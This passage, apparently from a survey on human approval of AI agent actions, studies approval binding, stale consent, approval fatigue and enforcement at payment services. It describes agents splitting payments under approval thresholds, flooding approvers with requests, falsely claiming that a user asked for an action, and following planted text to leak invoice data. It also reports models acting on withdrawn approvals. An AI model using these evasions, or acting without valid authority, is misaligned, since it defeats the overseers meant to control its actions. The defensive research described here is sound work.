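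The bookkeeper therefore depends on the page. ASU's gateway stops other websites from embedding its approval page. The page also never rebuilds a card that is already on screen, so the payment can't change between reading and signing. Alsaid and Mitchell warned about this kind of change in document software. Neither measure helps if someone takes over the page. Unlike an OASNT token, an ordinary passkey signature has no separate digest of the displayed text.

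The first version of the standard had an optional extension that let authenticators display the text of a transaction. Noor, of the security company StrongKey, explained on a developers' mailing list that W3C had to drop it from the second version because no browser had implemented it. Rusnak (2021) called this a great shame, since security keys with their own screens already existed. Lindemann (2024), in *Revised txAuthSimple extension*, proposed bringing it back and letting either the browser or the authenticator display the text. The original extension required the authenticator to do it, which ruled out ordinary security keys without screens.

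W3C's draft standard *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) partly solves this problem for payments. The browser itself shows the payee and the amount, in a way that a malicious page can't bypass, and includes the same details in the data that the authenticator signs. The bank can then check what the browser displayed as well as what the user signed.

The draft calls putting payment details in the challenge "a misuse of the challenge field", and ASU does something similar by including a digest of the payment in its challenge. W3C objects that the field exists to prevent replays, that every bank would invent its own format, and that nothing requires anyone to display the details. These objections don't make ASU's signature less valid, but the last one explains why ASU depends on the page to show the payment accurately.

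Secure Payment Confirmation moves trust from the page to the browser. That helps if the browser is on the bookkeeper's phone, but not if it runs on a machine the attacker controls. Secure Payment Confirmation also covers only payments. Lindemann complained that users had no comparable way to see and approve anything else, such as sharing health data with a hospital.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, after signers trusted a page that someone had altered. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that major news outlets called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. No AI agent took part, but the approval failed in the way described here.

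Bybit required at least three people to sign any transfer from the wallet involved. They signed through Safe{Wallet}, a web interface made by another company. The attackers broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the interface so that it misled only Bybit. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, employees approving a routine transfer saw what looked like a legitimate transaction to the intended destination. Their signatures instead gave the attackers control of the wallet.

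The signatures were genuine, and the blockchain executed what they authorised, so binding approval to content offered no protection. Requiring three signers didn't help much either, because all three relied on the same interface.

The signers might have caught the change on their signing devices. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructed how the real and altered transactions would have appeared in a browser wallet, and showed how a hardware device displays such a message. The two differed slightly, but the decisive parts were strings of code that a person can't read. The clearest sign was the field for the type of operation, and even that could have looked normal because Bybit had legitimately signed a similar operation before. If a device can't display this type of message, its owner has to sign without seeing its contents.

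Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that permits only the transfers Bybit needed, so that a device could show each one in readable form. They also suggest an internal service that checks every transaction against company policy before sending it. For invoice 83, the equivalent is a payment tool with a few fixed fields and a check at the payment service that doesn't depend on anyone reading the screen correctly.

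### What a second device adds

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from approving on a separate phone, although Bybit's losses might suggest one. They built a version of their gateway that shows the trusted card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature. This version gave the same results as ASU in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of a scripted attack and a simulated approver.

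The three exceptions came from standing grants, which only ASU offered in these tests. When the agent tried to reuse an earlier approval for a new recipient, grants protected the approver who sometimes overlooked details. But grants raised the attack's success rate against a careless approver from 30 to 70 percent, because one careless approval of a grant also covered its later uses.

The experiment couldn't have shown a benefit from the phone. The simulated agent could make any call and write any explanation, but it never altered what its own machine displayed, so a card on that machine was as reliable as one on a phone. The simulated agent was therefore weaker than the one in the researchers' own threat model, where the agent can reach the whole machine. If the tests had allowed the agent to alter the display, the card on its machine would have failed almost by definition. Only a study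 with people could show whether they read more carefully on a separate device.

The reasons to use the phone are therefore that it is separate from the agent's machine and that an auditor can check its signature. But the Bybit theft suggests that the phone also has to get the payment details by a route the attacker doesn't control and show them in a form the bookkeeper can read. If the phone loads the same altered page, the bookkeeper sees the same false payment.

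## When the approved call no longer has the approved effect

On Friday, the agent asks to delete duplicate invoices from the company's accounting system. The approval card on the bookkeeper's phone accurately shows the call, `delete invoices where status = "duplicate"`, and the number of matching invoices, 12. The bookkeeper approves the call to run on Monday morning. Over the weekend, a faulty import marks another 388 invoices as duplicates, so the approved call deletes 400 invoices on Monday.

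Binding doesn't catch this, because the call and its digest are the same on Monday. Only the database has changed.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, calls this failure *stale consent* and traces it to five causes:

- A name expands differently. An email to "finance team" also reaches someone who joined the list after the approval.
- A query matches more rows, as in the deletion.
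- A default changes. A payment call that leaves out the account uses whatever account is now the default.
- A pointer moves. "The latest contract" is now a different file.
- Something else that the effect depends on changes. If a colleague has already paid invoice 83 by hand, the approved payment becomes a second one.

The payment to Northfield avoids most of these because its call states the amount and the account, not just "invoice 83".

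Real products have had such faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for faults that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval never covered what ran, for example because the display left out some arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, but the approval stayed valid. For example, someone could approve a script that was rewritten before it ran, or a folder whose link was later changed to lead elsewhere. Most of the fixes check the relevant fact again when the action runs. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is in other products.

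### Approving the effect

The workshop paper's remedy is EffectGuard, a program that wraps around an agent's tools. For the deletion, it would work like this:

1. EffectGuard makes a trial run, which finds the invoices that the call would delete but doesn't delete them.
2. The bookkeeper approves the deletion of those 12 invoices instead of approving the query.
3. Just before the real deletion, EffectGuard works out the effect again. It lets the call run only if the new effect lies within the approved one:

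```
effect now  ⊆  approved effect
```

With 400 invoices the test fails, and the call doesn't run. If a colleague has deleted one of the 12 by hand, the other 11 are all on the approved list, so the call can go ahead.

The researchers tested EffectGuard on 1,377 valid tool calls proposed by language models, in four controlled settings. When an approval covered a tool, a session or a set of arguments, 7.8 percent of the proposals, or about 107, had an unsafe effect that was broader than the approved one. With EffectGuard none did, and it blocked no harmless calls. Because the settings were controlled, the 7.8 percent isn't an estimate for everyday use. Tools that look up a name or query when they run created many more opportunities for stale consent than tools that take concrete items.

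The study compared EffectGuard with two simpler methods. *Resolved-argument approval* replaces names with what they currently stand for before requesting approval, so "finance team" becomes eight addresses. It worked well where it applied, but it applied to only 49.0 percent of cases and still let unsafe effects through when a default or a pointer changed. *Snapshot locking* refuses the call if the recorded state has changed since the approval. It prevented all the unsafe effects but also blocked harmless calls. In the example, it would refuse the deletion because a colleague had already removed one of the 12 duplicates.

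HashiCorp's Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, combines a trial run with snapshot locking. A user can save the trial run as a plan and later apply it to "perform exactly these actions", in HashiCorp's words. An answer on the company's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that the plan includes a serial number, which increases with each new snapshot of the state. Terraform compares that number with the current one and refuses to apply the plan if they differ. A needless refusal is a small nuisance if the same engineer can make a new plan in a minute, but a larger one if a manager has to approve the action again.

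EffectGuard's subset test suits deletions and lists of recipients, where a smaller effect is usually safer. It suits payments less well, because the parts of a payment must all happen together. If the accounting system marked invoice 83 as paid but no money went to Northfield, the effect would be a subset of the approved one but still wrong.

### Inspecting the change before it becomes final

A trial run only predicts the effect, and the data can still change between the last check and the real call. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that avoids both problems. It uses database *transactions*, groups of changes that can be undone until the database *commits* them, making them permanent.

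Their main example is an invoice, so it adapts easily to invoice 83. The application has approved one change, but the database makes two:

```
approved:  invoice 83: pending → paid
actual:    invoice 83: pending → paid
           new notification about invoice 83
```

The notification comes from a *trigger*, a rule inside the database that runs when an invoice changes. It isn't part of the agent's call, and the database reports success. EffectMatch handles the call in six steps.

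1. The application specifies the approved changes. EffectMatch ties them to the current state of the task and to one execution.
2. EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every route by which the command could cause a lasting change. If it finds a route it can't classify, it stops.
3. It runs the command in a transaction and holds the transaction open.
4. It lists every change, including those made by triggers, and compares the list with the approved changes.
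5. If the two match exactly, it commits that same transaction. Otherwise it undoes everything, and the invoice stays pending.
6. It saves the decision, so that no later step treats a rejected change as a success.

On twelve business tasks, such as cancelling part of an order, EffectMatch committed all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 in which the researchers had made the result wrong. For comparison, a rule that inspects database commands before they run stopped all nine unapproved writes that were visible in the command. It stopped none of the 27 faults that arose inside the database, while EffectMatch stopped all of them.

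More careful review beforehand wouldn't have helped. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, but one case in each pair had a hidden extra effect. A reviewer has to make the same decision on both cases in a pair, so it can get only one of them right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the reviewer, reached that limit of 38 correct decisions by approving 8 clean cases and stopping 30 harmful ones. Checking the actual result gave the right answer in all 76 cases.

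The checks typically added about a millisecond to a task. However, EffectMatch locks the database tables it is watching until it commits or undoes the change, so it can't hold a transaction open all weekend while the bookkeeper decides. A company could use both methods by doing a trial run on Friday to list the 12 invoices for approval, then using a held transaction on Monday to check the real deletion against that list.

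Someone also has to specify the correct result in advance. In the largest test, on 206 tasks, EffectMatch kept all the correct results and committed no wrong ones. But the researchers used saved results from clean runs as the approved changes, and a company wouldn't have those for a new task.

### Which facts have to stay the same

Services that cannot make a trial run or hold a change open can still check whether the facts behind the approval have changed.

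*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. When a rule requires the user's consent, that consent works once. It covers only the same call on the same resource, with the same details shown to the user and the same *state revision*. The state revision is a digest of the data on which permission depends. For invoice 83, that data could include the invoice, Northfield's account and any freeze on payments to Northfield. If someone changes the account on Saturday, the revision changes and Friday's approval no longer counts.

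In customer-service tests, agents without LeanGuard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, while agents with it made none. These counts cover all of LeanGuard's rules, so they don't show how much the state revision contributed. The tests used a language model in place of the confirmation screen, and it sometimes produced incorrect evidence of consent, a step LeanGuard's proofs don't cover.

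Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured the contribution of such checks separately. A program changed conditions between approval and execution for 10,302 proposed actions, making 4,403 of them invalid. Shu then compared four kinds of check:

| What the check compared just before execution | Invalid actions that ran, out of 4,403 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since the only check was at approval | 4,403 |
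| The action | 2,665 |
| The state and the authority behind the action | 1,719 |
| The action, the state and the authority | 0 |

All four let all 5,899 valid actions run. But a check like this protects only the facts on its list. On a test suite built by other researchers, Shu's full version let 25 percent of 2,560 attacks through because the suite included conditions missing from Shu's list, including some about where data had come from. An earlier version refused valid actions because it compared an internal identifier that could change without any change in authority.

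Checking a narrower list of facts reduces needless refusals. Under the rule in *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), an action can go ahead after an unrelated change, as long as every fact it depends on is still current. If any of those facts is no longer current, the service changes nothing, and the agent has to start again from the current state.

A version number that covers too much can block approved changes. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five language models sent two changes to the same support ticket in one message, both approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the protected service refused the second. Similarly, if a bookkeeper approved thirty invoices on one page and they shared a version number, the first payment would block the other 29. Giving each invoice its own version number prevents this.

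### When someone withdraws the approval

If the bookkeeper changes their mind about invoice 83 on Sunday, the invoice stays the same, so a version check passes and Northfield gets paid. Santos-Grueiro tested the web's standard version check, a request header called `If-Match`, in two situations where someone withdrew an approval but left the data alone. The unapproved change went through in all 30 runs.

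Looking up the approval again before the payment helps, but someone can still withdraw it between that lookup and the payment. Two separate checks can also both pass when no valid approval exists. Suppose the bookkeeper approved version 7 of invoice 83 and never withdrew that approval. Northfield then corrected the invoice, and a manager approved version 8 but later withdrew that approval. A check for any live approval would find the bookkeeper's, and a check for any approval of the current version would find the manager's, even though no live approval covers version 8. The payment service has to find a single approval that is both live and for the current version.

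Under the general rule, which Santos-Grueiro calls *commit-time authorization*, at least one complete and current justification must cover a change at the moment it becomes permanent. This is difficult if one service stores approvals and another makes payments. The approval service can then issue a *reservation*, a single-use permission for exactly this payment that expires quickly. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same step that sends the money. With reservations, no unapproved change went through in the tests that `If-Match` had failed.

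Withdrawing an approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so reservations should expire quickly. In trials with sixteen programs working on separate records, a 300-millisecond lifetime was enough for nearly every request.

Telling the agent about a withdrawal helps but can't replace the check. Santos-Grueiro gave models tasks in which an approval or another condition changed partway through. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, the figures fell to 1 and 0. But an approval or condition can still change after the agent reads its last notice. In LangChain, a library for building agents, an approved call runs without rechecking the data, and the model isn't called again before it runs. In the tests, 28 changes went through this way without valid authority. A check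 at the tool and the service stopped all 28 in matching runs.

### When the reply gets lost

If the connection breaks, the agent's side may not receive confirmation that Northfield was paid. If the first payment went through and the agent tries again, the second call matches the approval exactly but pays Northfield twice.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) treats the approval as in use until the outcome of the first payment is known. AID-Guard queries the payment service for the final result. If the payment went through, AID-Guard sends no further request. If the service can confirm that the payment didn't go through and can permanently block the first request, AID-Guard may send one replacement. Otherwise, it leaves the payment marked as uncertain and does not retry automatically. This prevents a delayed first request and its replacement from both going through.

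Tong and colleagues tried this in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. In 30 trials they cancelled the first payment, Stripe refused a later attempt to confirm it, and one replacement went through. AID-Guard also requires the service to enforce the approved version of any changeable data that permission depends on, or to lock that data.

Such exact control can prevent agents from completing harmless tasks. In AID-Guard's strictest setting, the approval listed each permitted call with its arguments, and each entry could be used only once. Two models' completion rates on harmless tasks were 35 and 44 percentage points lower than without protection. In most of the additional failures, the agent had called an approved function with different arguments. Agents can often do a task correctly in several ways, but a list of exact calls may permit only one.

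### Where the effect can be checked

When the deletion ran on Monday, the agent runtime had the query but no record of the 388 extra invoices, which were only in the accounting system's database. A gateway would have had the same problem unless it requested a new trial run, and even then the data could have changed before the deletion. An authorization server is even less able to catch the change, because it issues its token before the call runs. The final check should therefore be part of the operation that makes the change, usually at the resource server.

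Measures on the agent's side can make these failures less frequent. *Mind the Gap* (2025), the first study devoted to the gap between check and action in language-model agents, combined rewriting prompts, watching for changes in the data, and joining a check and its action in one tool. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this combination cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 percent on a set of 66 tasks.

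How much a company can prevent depends on what the service offers. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| What the service offers | Example | What happens if the effect is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It can hold a change for inspection | A database transaction or a draft | Nothing becomes permanent |
| It can't hold a change, but a gateway has the only credential, writes each request from the approval, and can repeat a request without repeating its effect | A payment service behind a gateway | The gateway blocks a wrong request. If the service causes an unapproved effect, the gateway can only stop later steps |
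| Neither | An outside service with few controls | The effect stays, and the company can only stop later steps |

A service can often help ensure that an approved call has the approved effect by accepting a condition with the call. The accounting system could accept a list of 12 invoice numbers instead of a query, or delete the invoices only if their version numbers have not changed since approval.

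### Actions that nobody can take back

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classifies actions in advance by whether they are reversible, and requires explicit authorization for irreversible ones, such as sending an email. *Cordon* (2026) makes a similar distinction between changes to local files, which it can roll back, and anything that leaves the system, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for.

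The order of steps matters too. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a holiday. The flight is refundable and the hotel can be cancelled for a fee, but the confirmation email can't be unsent, so it has to wait until the other steps are settled. Likewise, the email telling Northfield that the money is on its way should go out only after the bank has confirmed the payment.

Sending a correction is a weak substitute for waiting. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where a system reverses an effect but one of its consequences remains. If Northfield ships goods because of the first email, a second email correcting it doesn't bring them back.

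When there is no trial run or rollback, a company still has some simpler safeguards. For an email to the finance team's mailing list, the mail server can look up the addresses on the list before asking for approval, then send the message only to those addresses. If the server has to send to the list itself, it can check as it sends that the list's version number has not changed since approval.

A limit is cruder but easy to add. If the bookkeeper approved 12 deletions, the accounting system can refuse to delete more than 12 invoices. This would have stopped the deletion of 400 invoices, but not the deletion of 12 that the bookkeeper hadn't approved.

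A delay lets the company cancel an action, provided that a person or a program checks it again in the meantime. Tong and colleagues tested this with Resend, an email service that can schedule messages. They cancelled ten scheduled emails before delivery and sent one replacement for each, with no duplicates. The protection against duplicates lasts only 24 hours, because that is how long Resend keeps the record it uses to recognise a repeated request.

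## Choosing which actions need approval, and who reviews them

An agent that handles a company's bills may make hundreds of tool calls a day, far more than the bookkeeper can check, so each enforcement point needs a rule for when to ask for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order: refuse whatever the company forbids, allow low-risk actions, and send everything else to a person. The paper sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Looking up an invoice changes nothing, so the agent can do it without asking. A payment to a stranger's account is hard to reverse, so it should wait for approval.

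### Triggers

The ASU gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built assigns each tool to a class, such as reading, sending, paying or deleting, and gives it a default outcome. Certain conditions, or *triggers*, then make the gateway ask for approval:

- The action is destructive.
- The recipient or account is new.
- The amount is above a threshold.
- The agent is acting without a request from the user.
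- The agent has done too much, or spent too much, within a set time.

The trigger that requires approval when an agent acts without a user's request is weak because the gateway relies on the agent to report whether there was a request. In the tests, a compromised agent wrote to its own memory under every approval design by claiming that the user had asked it to. Kodathala and colleagues therefore don't count this trigger as a defence.

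A trigger for new recipients should compare account numbers, because a new account can also use the name "Northfield Ltd".

These triggers can miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and no money moves. The paper proposes a monitor that records which data the agent used to make each file, so it can compare the attachment's origin with the user's restriction. The monitor detected 89 percent of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of runs with an unsafe effect fell from 43 to 5 percent for one agent.

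No single list of actions that need approval will suit everyone. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 safe, while the "cautious" one rated only 45 safe. Human reviewers might disagree more or less, but a company still has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can set a threshold for approval.

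### Splitting a payment

An agent can avoid an amount threshold by making several smaller payments. The fix is to add up recent payments as well:

```
ask if   the account is new
   or    a > L
   or    a + S > T
```

Here *a* is the amount of this payment, *L* is the limit for one payment, *S* is the total already paid in a recent period, and *T* is the limit for that period. Suppose both limits are 1,000 euros and the period is a week. A single payment of 1,200 euros for invoice 83 needs approval. If the agent splits it into two payments of 600 in the same week, the first goes through, but the second would bring the total to 1,200, so the payment service requires approval for it. The rule limits payments without approval to 1,000 euros a week, but it can't recover the 600 already paid.

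ASU's default policy requires approval after five actions or $200 in spending within ten minutes. In a scripted test, splitting a payment to avoid approval always worked without this limit and never worked with it. The limit counts everything except reads, across all agents acting for the same user. If it counted each session separately, an agent could get a new allowance by starting a new session.

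An agent that stayed just under 200 dollars in every ten minutes could still send almost 28,800 dollars a day to a known payee. A company can prevent this by adding a daily or monthly limit.

### Limits on pending requests

A compromised agent can also send so many requests that the approver eventually accepts a bad one. If the approver overlooks a problem with probability *m* each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval in *n* independent attempts is

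```
1 − (1 − m)ⁿ
```

If a reviewer has a 20 percent chance of overlooking the problem in a request, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 20 percent with one attempt, 49 percent with three, and 99 percent with twenty. Several agent runtimes allow twenty requests in a single turn. The implementation of ADR 0030, Microsoft's approval design, leaves limits on the number of requests to the program that uses it, so Kodathala and colleagues were able to open 50 pending requests.

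ASU shows one pending request per session and merges identical ones. It also allows at most three pending requests per user and six calls a minute per session. After three refusals, it locks the agent out.

Flooding always succeeded against a simulated approver who sometimes overlooks details when these limits were absent, and it still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time when they were in place. The researchers assumed the approver's error rates, so the figures don't predict how often flooding would succeed against a real bookkeeper. But the formula shows that a cap isn't enough alone, because each remaining request is another chance for a mistake. The card also has to make mistakes less likely.

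### Standing grants

A standing grant also reduces the number of approval requests, provided it fixes the account and limits the amounts, number of uses and duration. In ASU, a payment that crosses the limit for a time period needs new approval even if a grant covers it.

Grants work well only if the approver reads them. In the simulations, they stopped the agent from extending an approval to a new recipient when the approver read the card, but more than doubled the agent's success rate against a careless approver. These results depend on assumed error rates.

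Broad rules written in advance can also work less well than expected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only the actions that a model passed on to them. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

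The first group blocked 60 percent of the unrequested actions, the second 54 percent and the third 40 percent. After correction for multiple comparisons, the third group's rate was statistically different only from the first group's. People in the third group postponed most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. No real money was at stake. Yan also added some people to the third group without random assignment, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

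In the second group, the model had referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who still approved 46 percent of them. An automated reviewer that detects a problem and refers it to a person can therefore lose much of its benefit if the person approves the action anyway.

Yan suggests offering narrower rules based on what users repeatedly approve, such as a rule for a single recipient. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A payment service could therefore suggest a grant for Northfield after several approvals, but require the bookkeeper to review and confirm its limits.

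### Anthropic's study of approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* occurs when people see so many approval requests that they stop reading them carefully. It also leads them to turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

The largest test of approval fatigue in agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which compares people with auto mode, Claude Code's automated review. Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage that reasons about them. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and the two stages together 0.4 percent. The classifier doesn't read the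 agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for a bad action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

In ordinary use, people approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were reading some requests. The two rates measure slightly different things, though, because a user may reject a safe plan just to get a different design.

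For the main experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving it had no harmful effect.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

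Testers approved 800 commands that auto mode stopped, and stopped six that it allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, and let 110 through. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that auto mode alone would still let 11 percent through.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

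### How far to trust the comparison

The experiment is good evidence that many people approve dangerous commands when they appear among routine ones. The exact gap between people and auto mode is less certain. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The danger was also clear from the text of the commands, which made them easier for a classifier that reads commands to catch.

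The figures from real sessions are weaker evidence because those sessions weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic had already advised users not to replace careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work with manual approval, which could explain some of the extra harm in those sessions. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

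Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a safety research company, added synthetic attacks to real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks that planted instructions in what the agent read, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approval step, so this test shows little about what auto mode adds.

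Auto mode has more trouble when the danger isn't visible in the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested several automated reviewers on tasks where an ordinary command ran a project tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. With auto mode, 63 percent of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 15 percent of a broader set of 682 tasks. The study used another company's model as the classifier and a third company's as the agent, so these aren't failure rates for Anthropic's product. But any reviewer, human or model, who reads only the command would also lack information about what the tool does.

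Their remedy, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows a model what changed. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. The rate of harm fell to 8 percent on the hidden-tool tasks and 7 percent on the broader set. Caper wrongly blocked 1 percent of the harmless versions of the hidden-tool tasks. It can't undo a payment or a sent email, so it suits coding better than tasks like invoice 83.

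People also make better decisions with more information. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four screens.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
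| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, but the improvement from the first to the last is large. So 13.6 percent isn't a fixed limit on human attention. These volunteers made few decisions, and on average half the requests they saw were harmful, which probably kept them alert. They also took twice as long with the fullest screen as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, a hundred requests would take the bookkeeper 55 minutes, while five would take less than three minutes.

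### Simulations of how often to ask

Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to approve with every request in a session of ten tasks. They compared three rules:

| When the gateway asked | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| For every action | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

Under the selective rule, most of the harm came from actions that no longer triggered an approval request. These accounted for 25 of the 31 percentage points, and wrong approvals accounted for the other 6. The simulated approver did well on the few requests it still received. A company that reduces its approval prompts therefore needs another check on the actions it stops asking about.

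The difference between 35 and 31 percent is too small to settle the matter, and the order of the rules changes with the assumed rate of fatigue. Turan reached a similar result with a different model of the reviewer:

```
r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))
```

Here *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, *ℓ* is the number of requests so far, and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With *C* set to 25, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was asked about every action, and 42 percent got through when the reviewer was asked only about the riskiest 64 percent of actions. With *C* set to 50, 39 percent of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was asked about every action, and 22 percent got through under the best rule, which asked about 72 percent of actions.

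Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, but they started at about 17 percent, while Turan's formula starts at 100 percent. A company can't use either simulation to work out how many requests its own bookkeeper can handle.

### Two conclusions from the same evidence

Anthropic concludes that automated review should replace most approval prompts. If people approve 97 percent of requests and miss most dangerous ones, a classifier is safer because it isn't affected by fatigue, and the agent can work longer without stopping.

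Kodathala and colleagues instead argue that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter, and that each approval must name the exact action and come from outside the agent's reach. On this view, a company should reserve human approval for a few consequential actions and have a gateway or service enforce it.

These conclusions are compatible because they mostly concern different actions. Anthropic's evidence is about the many commands a coding agent runs in a day. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Wu and colleagues also recommend human review for high-stakes actions. In the invoice example, an automated reviewer could check the agent's scripts and file changes, while the payment service requires the bookkeeper's approval for new accounts and payments above 1,000 euros. The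 automated reviewer could also reject an obviously wrong payment before it reaches the bookkeeper. But its "allow" shouldn't count as the bookkeeper's approval, because the agent's runtime enforces auto mode and a compromised runtime could skip it.

They conflict if a company turns on automated review and then drops human approval for payments too. A model may be better than the bookkeeper at noticing two swapped digits in an account number, and language models did well when they had a trusted card. But the bookkeeper may know something that isn't in the agent's conversation, such as a phone call in which Northfield said it hadn't changed banks.

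A company can also check whether its approvers are still paying attention by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The payment service could occasionally show the bookkeeper a test request to pay an unknown account, with the payment itself disabled. If the bookkeeper approves it, the company should reduce the number of requests or improve the card before adding more triggers.
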